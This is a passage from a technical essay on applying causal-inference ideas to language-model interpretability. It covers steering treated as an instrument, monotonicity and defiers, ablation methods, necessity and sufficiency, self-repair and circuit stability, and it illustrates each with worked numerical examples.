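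Using the level itself avoids the cut-off. *Two-Stage Least Squares Estimation of Average Causal Effects* extends the method to treatments of varying intensity. Here steering raises the level by 1.4 on average, so the ratio is $0.30/1.4 = 0.21$ per level. This is an average of two different effects, weighted by how many prompts pass through each step. Moving from level 1 to 2 adds 0.10 for all 100 prompts, and moving from 2 to 3 adds 0.50 for the 40 that go that far. For a probe, the unit is also arbitrary, so doubling the scale of its scores halves the effect per unit.

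The compliers also change with the multiplier. Imbens and Angrist define a separate LATE for each pair of values of the instrument, because each pair can have different compliers. In the lottery, the men who would serve with a very low number but not with a middling one differ from those who would serve with a middling number but not with a high one. In the false-claims example, suppose that doubling the multiplier makes the model recognise the error on 15 of the 20 never-taker prompts, and that its correct answers on those 15 rise from 3 to 6. The LATE for the stronger setting is then $33/65 = 0.51$ instead of 0.60. The average fell because the new compliers are harder prompts, on which recognising the error helps less, and not because the effect on any given prompt changed.

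Resistance adds another complication because it can rise and then fall as steering gets stronger. In McKenzie and colleagues' tests, recoveries were most common slightly below the strength at which first attempts scored an average of 30 out of 100. Weaker steering caused little drift to recover from, and stronger steering often reduced the text to repetition. A response could therefore follow the vector at one strength, return to the topic at a higher strength, and become unreadable at an even higher one.

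## Monotonicity: whether steering ever pushes the wrong way

People use "monotonicity" for different claims, four of which matter for steering. For example, a response that follows the vector at one strength but not at a higher one is not monotone in strength, but it may still satisfy the monotonicity that the local average treatment effect requires. Here $m_i(\alpha)$ is the response of prompt $i$ at multiplier $\alpha$, such as its logit difference.

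| Short name | Claim | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| No defiers | No prompt's $M$ falls | $M_i(1) \ge M_i(0)$ for every $i$ |
| No harm | No prompt's $Y$ falls | $Y_i(1) \ge Y_i(0)$ for every $i$ |
| Rising response | Each prompt's response rises with the multiplier | $m_i(\alpha)$ never decreases in $\alpha$, for every $i$ |
| Rising average | The mean response rises with the multiplier | $\bar m(\alpha)$ never decreases in $\alpha$ |

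The rising average does not imply any of the others, as four invented prompts show. In this example, a probe supplies $M$, the model answers correctly whenever $m$ is above zero, and "on" means steering with a multiplier of 2.

| Prompt | $m(0)$ | $m(1)$ | $m(2)$ | $M$, off → on | $Y$, off → on | Claims it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −3 | 1 | 4 | 0 → 1 | 0 → 1 | None |
| 2 | 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 → 1 | 1 → 0 | No harm, rising response |
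| 3 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 → 1 | 1 → 1 | Rising response |
| 4 | −2 | −1 | 1 | 1 → 0 | 0 → 1 | No defiers |
| **Mean** | **−0.5** | **1.0** | **1.5** | **0.50 → 0.75** | **0.50 → 0.75** | |

Some common measures of steering test only the average effect. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026), for example, averages the logit difference over all prompts at each multiplier and then fits a slope, so the result doesn't show whether individual prompts move the wrong way.

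### What the assumption buys in a trial

A trial yields two success rates, which are not enough to determine four response shares. Assuming no harm sets one share to zero, and the rest follow:

$$p_{\text{helped}} = \bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0, \qquad p_{\text{always}} = \bar Y_0, \qquad p_{\text{never}} = 1 - \bar Y_1.$$

If accuracy rises from 50% to 55%, the formulas give 5% of prompts helped, 50% always right and 45% never right. That is correct for the earlier invented vector that helped 5% of prompts and harmed none. The formulas give the same answer for the vector that helped 35% and harmed 30%, where it is wrong, and the researcher cannot detect the error from the two averages.

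Assuming no defiers plays the same role for $M$, and it also makes the ratio of the two average effects equal to the compliers' effect. To see what happens without it, let $\tau$ be a group's average effect of $M$ on $Y$, meaning the outcome with $M=1$ minus the outcome with $M=0$. Steering moves a complier's $M$ from 0 to 1, which changes $Y$ by $\tau_{\text{complier}}$ on average. It moves a defier's $M$ from 1 to 0, which changes $Y$ by $-\tau_{\text{defier}}$. Under the exclusion restriction nobody else's $Y$ changes, so

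$$\frac{\bar Y_1 - \bar Y_0}{\bar M_1 - \bar M_0} = \frac{\pi_{\text{complier}}\,\tau_{\text{complier}} - \pi_{\text{defier}}\,\tau_{\text{defier}}}{\pi_{\text{complier}} - \pi_{\text{defier}}}.$$

Caro-Burnett (2026), in *Toggling the Defiers to Relax Monotonicity*, derives the same expression. Suppose again that 100 prompts contain false claims and that $M$ is whether the model recognises the error. Steering makes it recognise the error on 50 prompts, where recognition has an effect of 0.4, so the model gains 20 correct answers. On 20 other prompts steering makes it stop recognising the error. There the effect of recognition is 1.0, so the model loses 20 correct answers. The ratio is

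$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4 - 0.2 \times 1.0}{0.5 - 0.2} = \frac{0}{0.3} = 0.$$

Recognising the error helps in both groups, and the researcher would conclude that it does nothing.

Rearranging the formula separates the bias from the compliers' effect:

$$\text{ratio} = \tau_{\text{complier}} + \frac{\pi_{\text{defier}}}{\pi_{\text{complier}} - \pi_{\text{defier}}}\,(\tau_{\text{complier}} - \tau_{\text{defier}}).$$

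The fraction in front of the brackets is 2/3 in the example, but it would be 9 with 50% compliers and 45% defiers. The bias vanishes if there are no defiers or if $M$ has the same average effect in both groups. *Sensitivity of LATE Estimates to Violations of the Monotonicity Assumption* (Noack, 2021) builds on this with a method in which users set limits on the share of defiers and the difference in outcomes between the groups to calculate bounds on the compliers' effect.

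Even a few defiers can reverse the sign of the ratio. Suppose 50% of cases are compliers, among whom $M$ lowers $Y$ by 0.05, and 5% are defiers, among whom it lowers $Y$ by 1.0. The ratio is then $+0.06$, although $M$ lowers $Y$ in both groups. *Phase transition of the monotonicity assumption in learning local average treatment effects* (2021) proves that a trial with a small share of defiers can produce the same data as a trial with none, even though the compliers' effects in the two trials have opposite signs. The risk of a reversed sign is greatest when the apparent effect is small relative to the share of defiers.

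When runs are paired and repeatable, the researcher can see which prompts are defiers and average the two groups separately. In the false-claims example, the two averages are 0.4 and 1.0, provided the exclusion restriction holds.

### Which claims the steering experiments refute

Three of the four claims are about every prompt, so a single counterexample is enough to refute any one of them. Braun and colleagues found that, at a multiplier of 1, about a third of their prompts had a lower logit difference than with no steering. This refutes the claim of a rising response, but not the claim of no harm under greedy decoding, because the logit difference can fall from 4 to 3, for example, without changing the answer. If the model samples between the two options, however, any fall in the logit difference makes the intended answer less likely, so steering lowered the success rate on those prompts.

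Tan and colleagues' negative slopes also refute the rising response, for a reason that is visible when we pair each multiplier with its opposite:

$$s = \frac{1}{7}\sum_{\lambda > 0} \lambda\,\big[m(\lambda) - m(-\lambda)\big].$$

If the response never fell as the steering multiplier rose from −1.5 to 1.5, every bracket would be zero or positive, and so would the slope. A negative slope therefore proves that the response fell somewhere in that range, possibly only where the researchers were subtracting the vector.

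Testing the assumption that steering does no harm requires looking at which answers changed. The 52 decisions that Li and Li's steering spoiled in Phi-3.5-mini are firm counterexamples. The 13 spoiled in Qwen2.5-7B are weaker evidence, because Kübler and colleagues saw a similar share of outcomes switch when they changed only the hardware or software.

None of these results shows that defiers exist. For instance, a vector that raises a probe's reading at the steered layer raises it on every prompt, even if the logit difference falls on many of them. A direction that moves a probe's reading can also have little effect on behaviour. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) compared 14 directions, ranging from one suited to probing to the difference between two average activations. At the same level of side effects, the direction suited to probing steered weakly, and its cosine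 similarity with the difference in averages was 0.25 to 0.46.

To find defiers, a researcher has to record a meaningful $M$ for each prompt in both runs. *Time in the Residual Stream* (2026), a study of how models represent short and long time horizons, recorded something close to this by using a probe at the final layer to read the horizon as steering strength rose from zero to one. S-shaped curves fitted the readings almost perfectly, with a median $R^2$ of 0.99999 over 468 fits. But each curve describes a combination of model, condition and layer, so the result supports a rising average for $M$ without showing whether $M$ rises for every prompt.

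One published measure may not bear on any of the four claims. Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues (2026), in *The Sharp Directions Are Against You*, define the anti-steer rate as the share of inputs for which

$$\Delta = P(\text{target token}) - P(\text{anti-target token})$$

is below zero, averaged over ten strengths. Suppose steering raises the target's probability from 10% to 40% and lowers the other token's from 90% to 60%. The steered $\Delta$ is −0.2, so the input counts as anti-steered although steering moved it a long way in the intended direction. Azizi and colleagues call $\Delta$ a shift, so they may have subtracted the unsteered value, but the formula as printed does not.

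Their explanation of why the same vector pushes different inputs in different directions is more useful here. For a small multiplier,

$$m_i(\alpha) \approx m_i(0) + \alpha\, g_i \cdot v,$$

where $g_i$ describes how sensitive prompt $i$'s response is to each activation. For the average to rise, $g_i \cdot v$ has to be positive on average. For every response to rise, it has to be positive for every prompt. Azizi and colleagues found directions along which the later layers turn tiny changes into large changes in behaviour, and they argue that these effects vary erratically from input to input. Such directions typically made up only 1–5% of a CAA vector's squared length, so a vector can look almost entirely well-behaved and still push some prompts the wrong way.

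### Prompts that do not move

Weak steering may not change the outcome for a prompt, which is compatible with all four claims. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, try to steer such prompts successfully by adapting the multiplier. Their method draws candidate multipliers from a normal distribution and tests how far each one shifts the logit difference. The distribution's mean and spread depend on the cosine similarity between the steering vector and a vector for the prompt's concept.

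About a quarter of their prompts remained "anti-steerable", by which they mean that the logit difference barely shifts at standard strengths. Tan and colleagues use the word for prompts with a negative slope, so the two figures cannot be compared, at least on the stated definitions.

Becker and colleagues' detailed results make the difference less clear. They report the share of prompts that shifted in the intended direction and the share that did so by at least 0.2, their threshold for an effective shift. We can subtract these shares to get the following breakdown for four datasets, each steered with its own vector.

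| Dataset | Intended direction, 0.2 or more | Intended direction, under 0.2 | No shift in the intended direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-awareness as an AI | 55.2% | 13.0% | 31.8% |
| Neutral corrigibility | 58.7% | 7.5% | 33.8% |
| Short-sighted choices | 48.3% | 3.4% | 48.3% |
| Cooperation with other AIs | 38.8% | 6.0% | 55.2% |

The last column combines prompts that didn't move with prompts that moved the wrong way. Logits are continuous, so very few prompts should have stayed exactly the same, and most of those in the column probably moved the wrong way, if only slightly. Becker and colleagues' headline results are better because they use the best of ten vectors for each dataset, often one built for a different behaviour. With those vectors, an average of 74% of prompts shifted as intended. The remaining 26% is close to the quarter they describe as resistant, so that group may also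 include many prompts that moved the wrong way.

They found that a multiplier of 8 almost always shifts the logit difference but often makes the text incoherent or off-topic. They do not report which way the previously unmoved prompts shifted. If the logit difference changes roughly linearly with the multiplier, a prompt whose logit difference falls by 0.1 at a multiplier of 1 falls by 0.8 at a multiplier of 8, which is enough to make a narrowly correct answer wrong. A larger multiplier can therefore harm a prompt that a smaller one left unmoved.

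Becker and colleagues also plotted the chosen multiplier against the share of prompts that shifted as intended, and the trend was flat. Each point is a different dataset, so the plot does not show how any one prompt or dataset responds to a larger multiplier.

### Why a response can rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, analysed a simplified language model in which steering adds a fixed amount $s_z$ to the logit of each token $z$ per unit of strength. The token's probability is then

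$$p_z(\alpha) = \frac{p_z(0)\,e^{\alpha s_z}}{\sum_k p_k(0)\,e^{\alpha s_k}}.$$

A token's probability rises as long as its push $s_z$ is larger than the average push, weighted by the current probabilities. But stronger steering moves probability towards the tokens with the largest push, so this average keeps growing and eventually passes $s_z$, after which the token's probability falls. Here is an invented case of steering towards joy.

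| Next token | Push | $\alpha = 0$ | $\alpha = 2$ | $\alpha = 4$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| fine | 0 | 90.0% | 42.6% | 2.5% |
| happy | 1 | 9.0% | 31.5% | 13.8% |
| ecstatic | 2 | 1.0% | 25.9% | 83.7% |
| **happy or ecstatic** | | **10.0%** | **57.4%** | **97.5%** |

Whether the response to steering is monotone depends on what the researcher measures. With stronger steering, the probability of a joyful word keeps rising, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved for the target concept in their model. But the probability of "happy" itself rises and then falls, so if "happy" is the right word, strong steering makes a good answer less likely. The peak depends on each prompt's starting probabilities, so no single multiplier is best for all prompts.

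In tests on eleven real models, most concept tokens showed this rise and fall. The concept's overall frequency mostly followed an S-shaped curve, with exceptions where punctuation became the most probable next token and the text degenerated.

According to the theory, for small multipliers, the model's average prediction error on its training text also grows with $\alpha^2$, whereas the shift in the target is roughly proportional to $\alpha$. Halving a small multiplier reduces the shift by about half and the added error by about three quarters.

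Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that as the steering multiplier grows, a transformer's logits approach values that depend only on the vector, not on the prompt. In a multiple-choice test, the model would then give the same letter to every question. If the right answers were split evenly between A and B, it would get half of them right, and steering would have harmed every prompt it had correctly answered with the other letter. A sufficiently large multiplier therefore violates "no harm" for almost any model that did reasonably well before steering.

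Even the average response can fall as steering gets stronger. Pinto (2026), in *Activation Steering Transfer to Agents*, steered models in ordinary chat and as tool-using agents. With OLMo-2-7B, the agent's average response rose to 0.995 at a strength of 30 and dropped to −0.005 at 43, after its text had lost coherence. The agent needed about 20 units more strength than the chat model to reach half of the effect when this was estimated from a fitted S-shaped curve, but 3.6 units less when it was estimated from the point where the response first crossed one half. Pinto excluded the case because these estimates disagreed. With Gemma-3-12B, the agent reached half of the maximum effect at 62% of the strength that chat required, so a multiplier that is moderate in one setting may be strong in another.

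*What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) found that, on average across many behaviours, steering produced less coherent outputs than prompting, with coherence scores of 49.3 and about 88 respectively.

The way models encode features may be a deeper obstacle to a response that rises with steering strength. Braun points out that steering relies on models encoding a feature's strength as distance along its direction, and that this often holds only over a limited range. Some small networks instead use different distances along one direction to represent entirely different categories. Steering harder would then produce something different rather than more of the same feature.

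### Weaker assumptions

Researchers need to assume some form of monotonicity only when they observe a single outcome for each unit, as in logs of past conversations or experiments on people.

One option is to assume monotonicity only within each type of prompt. Suppose a vector mostly raises the logit of "Yes", and half the test questions have "Yes" as the correct answer.

| Intended answer | Share of prompts | Correct unsteered | Correct steered |
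|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | 50% | 50% | 80% |
| No | 50% | 60% | 45% |
| **All** | **100%** | **55%** | **62.5%** |

Assuming that steering harms no prompt would give 7.5% helped and none harmed. A more reasonable assumption here is that steering harms no "Yes" prompt and helps no "No" prompt, which gives 15% helped and 7.5% harmed. That 7.5% is also Kallus's lower bound with the intended answer as the covariate, so this assumption gives the least harm that the data allow.

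This is plausible for a vector whose main effect is on one answer token. It is less plausible in general, because answer labels left most of the variation unexplained in many of Tan and colleagues' datasets. Finer groups might work better. *Curveball Steering* (2026) found that different steering directions work better in different regions of a model's activation space, so prompts with similar activations may respond more alike than prompts with the same label. A researcher would still need to check this with paired runs on some prompts.

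In 2017, the economist Clément de Chaisemartin proposed another relaxation, which allows defiers if compliers are at least as numerous among units with the same pair of potential outcomes. Each defier then cancels out one complier with the same pair, and the ratio gives the average effect on the remaining compliers.

The example with a ratio of zero can satisfy this condition. Suppose recognising the error corrects the answer for 20 of the 50 compliers and all 20 defiers, but makes no difference for the other 30 compliers. The effects on the defiers and on the 20 compliers who benefit cancel in the ratio. Zero is therefore the correct effect for the remaining 30 compliers, though a reader could easily mistake it for the effect on all 50. If only 15 compliers benefited, the condition would fail and the ratio would be $(0.15 - 0.20)/0.30 = -0.17$, even though recognition never made an answer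 worse.

De Chaisemartin's relaxation is the most plausible of these for a vector that moves $M$ the right way on a large majority of prompts. A researcher can test it on prompts that are easy to rerun before relying on it for logged conversations.

Monotonicity needs a different definition when text is sampled, because whether steering lowers $M$ in a single run depends on how the steered and unsteered runs are coupled. If steering makes $M=1$ less likely on a prompt, no coupling, not even a counterfactually stable one, can prevent $M$ from falling in some runs. The researcher can instead assume that steering never lowers any prompt's *probability* of $M=1$, which is similar to what economists call stochastic monotonicity. The researcher can test this assumption without any coupling by running prompts repeatedly with and without steering.

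Caro-Burnett's design uses two instruments. The first must produce at least as many compliers as the second and no more defiers, and at least one of these counts must differ between the instruments. The difference between the instruments' effects on $Y$, divided by the difference between their effects on $M$, is then a weighted average of the compliers' and defiers' effects, with no negative weights. An example with two steering vectors uses the same effects as before, 0.4 for compliers and 1.0 for defiers.

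| Vector | Compliers | Defiers | Effect on $M$ | Effect on $Y$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 50% | 20% | 0.30 | 0 |
| Second | 30% | 30% | 0 | −0.18 |
| **Difference** | | | **0.30** | **0.18** |

The estimate is $0.18/0.30 = 0.6$, between the two true effects, whereas the first vector alone gave zero. Caro-Burnett applied the design to cash incentives for 17,309 Colombian students and estimated that enrolling in tertiary education raised the chance of graduating by 75 percentage points. Treating all the incentives as one instrument gave −120 points, an impossible value with a very large standard error.

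The design suits steering poorly because the obvious pair of instruments is one vector at two strengths, and extra strength will often add defiers as well as compliers. If half the strength produces 25% compliers and 10% defiers, its effect on $Y$ is also zero, and so is the new estimate.

Two different vectors could meet the condition, but the design also assumes that each unit responds in the same direction to both instruments. Braun found pairs of vectors for the same behaviour whose effects on individual prompts were negatively correlated, which suggests that a prompt can comply with one vector and defy the other. The exclusion restriction would also have to hold for both vectors, but Ong and colleagues found many kinds of side effects in the vectors they tested.

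## Ablation and the prompts that depend on a component

Researchers usually ablate a component to find out whether the model needs it. If accuracy falls from 80% to 60% when they remove an attention head, a quarter of the right answers seem to have depended on it. That figure is too low if removing the head also corrected some wrong answers, as in this invented case:

| | Right after ablation | Wrong after ablation | Total |
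|---|---|---|---|
| **Right when intact** | 45 | 35 | 80 |
| **Wrong when intact** | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| **Total** | 60 | 40 | 100 |

Ablating the head turned 35 of the model's 80 successes into failures and 15 of its failures into successes, a net loss of 20 prompts, or 25% of the original successes. The head was therefore necessary for 44% of the successes, and it prevented a right answer on 15 other prompts.

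### Necessity and sufficiency

Pearl defined these quantities formally in 1999. Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, a paper first presented in 2000, worked out what data can reveal about them. The *probability of necessity* (PN) applies to cases where a cause and an outcome both occurred, and it is the probability that the outcome would not have occurred without the cause. Here the cause is the component's normal output and the outcome is a right answer. If $Y(0)$ is the intact model's result and $Y(1)$ the result after ablation, then

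$$\mathrm{PN} = P\big(Y(1)=0 \mid Y(0)=1\big) = \frac{35}{80} = 44\%.$$

The *probability of sufficiency* (PS) applies to cases where neither occurred, and it is the probability that introducing the cause would have produced the outcome. For an ablation, it is the share of failures that putting the component back would correct:

$$\mathrm{PS} = P\big(Y(0)=1 \mid Y(1)=0\big) = \frac{35}{40} = 88\%.$$

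Both fractions count the same 35 harmed prompts, but they can differ widely. If a model answers all 100 prompts correctly and ablation makes 5 of those answers wrong, PN is 5% and PS is 100%. Interpretability researchers also use "sufficient" in another sense, to describe a group of components that reproduces a behaviour when everything else is ablated.

With only the two success rates, a researcher can calculate bounds. Tian and Pearl's bounds on PN are the earlier bounds on the harmed share, divided by the intact model's success rate:

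$$\frac{\max(0,\; 0.8-0.6)}{0.8} \;\le\; \mathrm{PN} \;\le\; \frac{\min(0.8,\; 1-0.6)}{0.8},$$

so PN lies between 25% and 50%. The lower bound is the net loss as a share of successes. It equals PN only under monotonicity, which here means that ablation never corrects a wrong answer. Tian and Pearl point out that epidemiologists often report this ratio as the share of cases due to an exposure without stating the assumption. Paired, repeatable runs make the assumption unnecessary.

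### Zero, mean and resample ablation

Later layers still need some input from an ablated component, so the researcher has to choose a replacement. Zero ablation uses zero, mean ablation uses the component's average output over a set of reference prompts, and resample ablation uses its output on a different prompt. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value for the model.

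*Thinking Sparks!* (2025) explains the difference by splitting a component's output on prompt $x$ into its average and a deviation, $a(x) = \mu + \delta(x)$. Zero ablation removes both parts. Mean ablation removes only the deviation, and resampling replaces it with another prompt's deviation.

Suppose a neuron's activation is 5 on true statements and 3 on false ones, and the model answers "true" whenever the activation exceeds 3.5. Half of the test statements are true.

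| Replacement | Model's answer | True statements | False statements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Varies | Right | Right | 100% |
| Zero | Always "false" | Wrong | Right | 50% |
| Mean (4) | Always "true" | Right | Wrong | 50% |
| Resample | Depends on the other prompt | Right half of the time | Right half of the time | 50% on average |

Zero and mean ablation both cut accuracy to 50% and both give a PN of 50%, but they harm opposite halves of the test set. The effect of removing the neuron on a given statement is therefore undefined until the researcher specifies what value replaces its activation.

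Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put all the replacements on one scale. They paired each true statement with a false one that differed only in the attribute it asserted. A dose of +1 leaves the neuron at its normal activation, −1 gives it the activation from the paired statement, and 0 puts it halfway between. A replacement value $v$ has the dose

$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta},$$

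where $m$ is the midpoint of the pair's two activations and $\Delta$ is the paired statement's activation minus the prompt's own. In the example, mean ablation gives every statement a dose of 0. Zero ablation gives true statements a dose of −4, far beyond the activation of a false statement, and gives false statements +4, which strengthens the signal that they are false.

In the four models that Ahmad and colleagues tested, mean ablation was roughly neutral on average, but its dose reached 5.1 on single pairs because pairs with a small $\Delta$ get a large dose. Resampling from a balanced set was about equally likely to produce almost no change or a full swap.

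*Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) ablated five attention heads in Llama-3.1-8B. Performance on school mathematics problems fell by 40.6% with zero ablation and 36.3% with mean ablation, compared with about 6% for five random heads. Although the average drops are similar, the two ablation methods may have caused errors on different problems.

Zero and mean ablation are more likely to agree when a component's mean activation is close to zero, since the two replacements are then almost identical. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2025) reports correlations of 0.988 to 0.999 between the performance drops from the two methods in most models, whose mean activations were near zero. The correlation was 0.541 in GPT-2, where mean activations were often not near zero.

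The choice of ablation method should depend on the question. Zero ablation suits someone who plans to delete the component. Mean ablation tests whether the model depends on the part of the component's output that varies between prompts, and resampling tests whether it depends on the information from this prompt.

### Self-repair

Ablating a component may also leave the model's answer to a prompt unchanged because other components compensate, which researchers call self-repair. In 2023, Kevin Wang and colleagues found that ablating the heads that normally supplied a name in GPT-2 small made "backup" heads more active. That same year, McGrath and colleagues found similar compensation between layers of a larger model and named it the Hydra effect. In 2024, Rushing and Nanda concluded that self-repair was noisy and probably had no single mechanism.

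Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026), in *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, measured how much of the damage other components repair. Their models completed sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Certain heads retrieve the right name, Mary, and raise its logit, while others, called copy-suppression heads, lower it. The researchers ablated retrieval heads and recorded the margin, the logit of the right name minus that of the wrong one. They split the loss of margin, $H$, into

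$$H = D - R - B - N.$$

$D$ is the direct contribution of the ablated heads. $R$ is the gain from weaker copy suppression, because there is less to suppress once the retrieval heads are gone. $B$ is the net change in what all other components contribute, and $N$ comes from a final rescaling of the activations.

Gupta and colleagues also held the main compensating heads at their original outputs, so they could not respond to the damage. The table gives averages in logits over 2,000 prompts for four of the six Pythia models they compared.

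| Parameters | Contribution removed | Loss of margin | Loss with compensation blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 410 million | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| 1 billion | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| 6.9 billion | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| 12 billion | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

In the smallest model, the average margin was slightly larger after ablation than before. When compensation was blocked, the average margin fell by nearly as much as the ablated heads had contributed. A prompt unaffected by ablation may therefore still have used the component. These are average margins, so they do not show how many answers changed.

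Larger models repaired less of the damage in this experiment. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) seems to find the opposite, but it ablated the same number of heads in each model, while Gupta and colleagues compared models after removing similar contributions. It ablated the five strongest induction heads, which help a model continue a repeated sequence, in several models. This destroyed between 3.6% and 63.7% of the capability. The effect was smallest in GPT-2-large, one of the larger models, where five heads are a tiny part of the total of 720. A large model can have many spare heads for one task and still repair little of a given amount of damage in another task.

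Spare components also make PN misleading when a researcher ablates one component at a time. If either of two heads can supply the answer, ablating only one spoils no answers, so each has a PN of zero even though ablating both may spoil every answer.

Ahmad and colleagues argue that the components that seem to compensate are usually not reacting to damage at all. They call many of them counterweights, because they push against a component's signal in the intact model and push less when that signal weakens. For a downstream direction $r$, they found that its contribution to the answer roughly follows a straight line,

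$$E_r(\lambda) = \mathrm{own}_r + \gamma_r\lambda,$$

where $\lambda$ is the dose and a negative $\gamma_r$ marks a counterweight. Of 81 directions that the ablated neurons could influence, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted to three doses also predicted the results at doses in between, with an $R^2$ of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. A component that switched on only after serious damage would have produced a step instead of a line. Ahmad and colleagues do not rule out such components elsewhere, and they selected the directions for their links to words about truth and falsity.

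If they are right, "repair" is a slightly misleading name. Suppose a head adds 0.8 to the margin but also triggers an offsetting effect that subtracts 0.7. Removing the head lowers the margin by only 0.1, and most answers survive. PN is correct that those answers did not depend on the head's presence, but this does not mean the head did nothing. Holding the offsetting effect fixed, as Gupta and colleagues did, measures the head's direct effect in the sense of mediation analysis.

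### How much a component's effect varies between prompts

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, measured this variation for single connections between components in GPT-2 small. For each prompt and each connection, they replaced what passed along the connection with its value from an altered version of the prompt, and recorded the change in the output. The changes for a given connection often had a standard deviation of about half their mean.

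These scores were exact, so the spread reflects real differences between the pairs of prompts. If the scores followed a normal distribution, a connection with this spread would have the opposite effect on about 2% of prompts. With a popular approximation based on gradients, the standard deviation often exceeded the mean. In those cases, at least 16% of the scores would have the opposite sign under the same assumption, some only because of approximation error. A negative approximate score is therefore weak evidence that a connection obstructed the model on that prompt.

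Researchers average such scores over a dataset and keep the most important connections, which they call a circuit. Méloux and colleagues tested how stable circuits are on three tasks and three models. They resampled each dataset 100 times with replacement and repeated the search each time, using the approximate scores. They measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of connections in both divided by the number in either. The average overlap was 0.56, so two circuits of 20 connections each would share about 14. A small change in a connection's average score can move it across the cut-off.

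The choice of method mattered even more. One task asks the model for a year later than the one in the prompt. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, one version of the search used mean ablation and added up the scores, while another used values from altered prompts and took the median. The resulting circuits had 28 and 10 connections and shared only three, a reported overlap of 0.086. Yet they failed to match the full model's output about equally often, on 19% and 20% of inputs. This could happen if different parts of the model can do the same job.

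Méloux and colleagues suggest an average overlap of 0.8 as a tentative minimum for calling a circuit stable. A circuit that meets this minimum still describes the average prompt, and some prompts may not depend on it.

### Removing a falsehood from Minerva-7B

Davide and Collovà (2026) found in *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* that ablation can also correct answers. They tested Minerva-7B, a model trained on Italian and English, on 125 prompts that combined 25 facts with five ways of asserting a falsehood. One was a question about how many inhabitants London, "capital of France", has. The model answered 29 of the 125 prompts wrongly. In 25 of those 29, the true word still ranked among the top ten candidates when the researchers translated the model's internal activations into vocabulary.

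The researchers used only these 25 prompts for the ablation. They removed the direction for the false word from layers 19 to 29 and ran three control ablations on the same prompts.

| Direction removed | Answers corrected | Outputs changed |
|---|---|---|
| False word | 11 | 22 |
| Random | 0 | 7 |
| Unrelated word | 0 | 3 |
| True word | 0 | 12 |

Removing the false word's direction also partly corrected 5 answers, left 6 unchanged and made 3 worse. Two people graded the results for the false word and the random direction without knowing which was which. They agreed on whether the model had corrected itself in 84% of the false-word answers. An automatic check, which tends to count too many corrections, graded the other two controls. The true-word control is the most informative because it changed 12 outputs without correcting any, so disturbing the model is evidently not enough to correct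 its answers.

The ablation was tested only on prompts the model had answered wrongly, so there were no right answers to spoil. The three answers that became worse went from wrong to no real answer. We therefore cannot estimate PN or the average effect on accuracy from this experiment. The model had answered 96 of the 125 prompts correctly, and if the same ablation spoiled more of those than the 11 it improved, it could do more harm than good overall. This is a real possibility because a model may need the false word to reject the claim.

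The correction rate of 44% also applies only to errors where the truth was readable. We cannot tell whether readability made a correction more likely, because the researchers did not run the ablation on the four errors where the truth was unreadable. And 18 of the 25 prompts assumed the falsehood while asking about something else, so the result is weak evidence about other kinds of misleading prompt.

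Davide and Collovà ran a separate test on right answers, using a different ablation. Removing the direction for the true word made that word disappear from 99 of 116 right answers, a PN of 85%, compared with 3 for a random direction. But the direction may be necessary only for producing the word. One output still described the painter of the Mona Lisa as an Italian artist, but gave "Italian painter" as the name. The researchers treat this test as a check that the ablation removes what it should.

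### Matched random ablations

Removing almost any large group of neurons will change some answers. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Concentrated Causal Influence, Distributed Diagnostic Information*, measured this background effect in models that take speech as input. The models had to decide whether an older person describing a picture was cognitively healthy or impaired. For each answer, the researchers selected the 0.5% of MLP neurons whose activity was most specific to it and set them to zero. They compared each selected set with 20 random sets that had the same number of neurons in every layer.

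In the model Kimi-Audio, ablating one selected set of "healthy" neurons changed 88% of the correct "healthy" answers to "impaired". Ablating random sets of the same size changed 16% on average. The selected set's probability of necessity (PN) is 88%, but part of that could come from removing any set that large. At least 72% of the correct answers changed when the selected set was ablated but would not have changed under a typical random ablation.

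Seven of the 24 selected sets had clearly larger effects than their random sets. The selected neurons might have mattered only because they were unusually active, so Zhao and colleagues also compared the eight strongest sets with neurons of similar activity, and six of the eight had larger effects.

Even so, a PN of 88% does not mean that these neurons detect healthy speech. Ablating them mainly pushed all the answers in one direction, as zero ablation of the invented true-or-false neuron did. Most recordings moved towards "impaired", including ones that the model had misclassified, and a single constant shift accounted for 91% of the change in the model's log-odds.

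It would seem natural to compare a selected set with its random sets recording by recording, using a paired test. When Zhao and colleagues applied such a test to random sets alone, it declared 75–95% of them significantly different from the others. The models' outputs involve no chance, so any two sets produce consistent differences on the same recordings. To find out whether a selected set is special, the researcher has to compare its effect $x$ with the spread of effects among the $K$ random sets:

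$$t = \frac{x-\bar y}{s_y\sqrt{1+1/K}},$$

in which $\bar y$ is the random sets' average effect and $s_y$ is the standard deviation of their effects. The Minerva experiment compared 11 corrections with none for a single random direction. This is strong evidence that those two directions differ, but several random directions would have made a better control.

Sometimes no random set of components makes a good control. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* linked a capability in Pythia-2.8B to 443 of the model's 1,024 heads, and removing them destroyed 97.1% of it. A random set with the same number of heads in each layer had to include 222 of the 443, and removing that set destroyed 90.5%. Removing random heads from outside the 443 destroyed only 2.9%, but those heads came from different layers.

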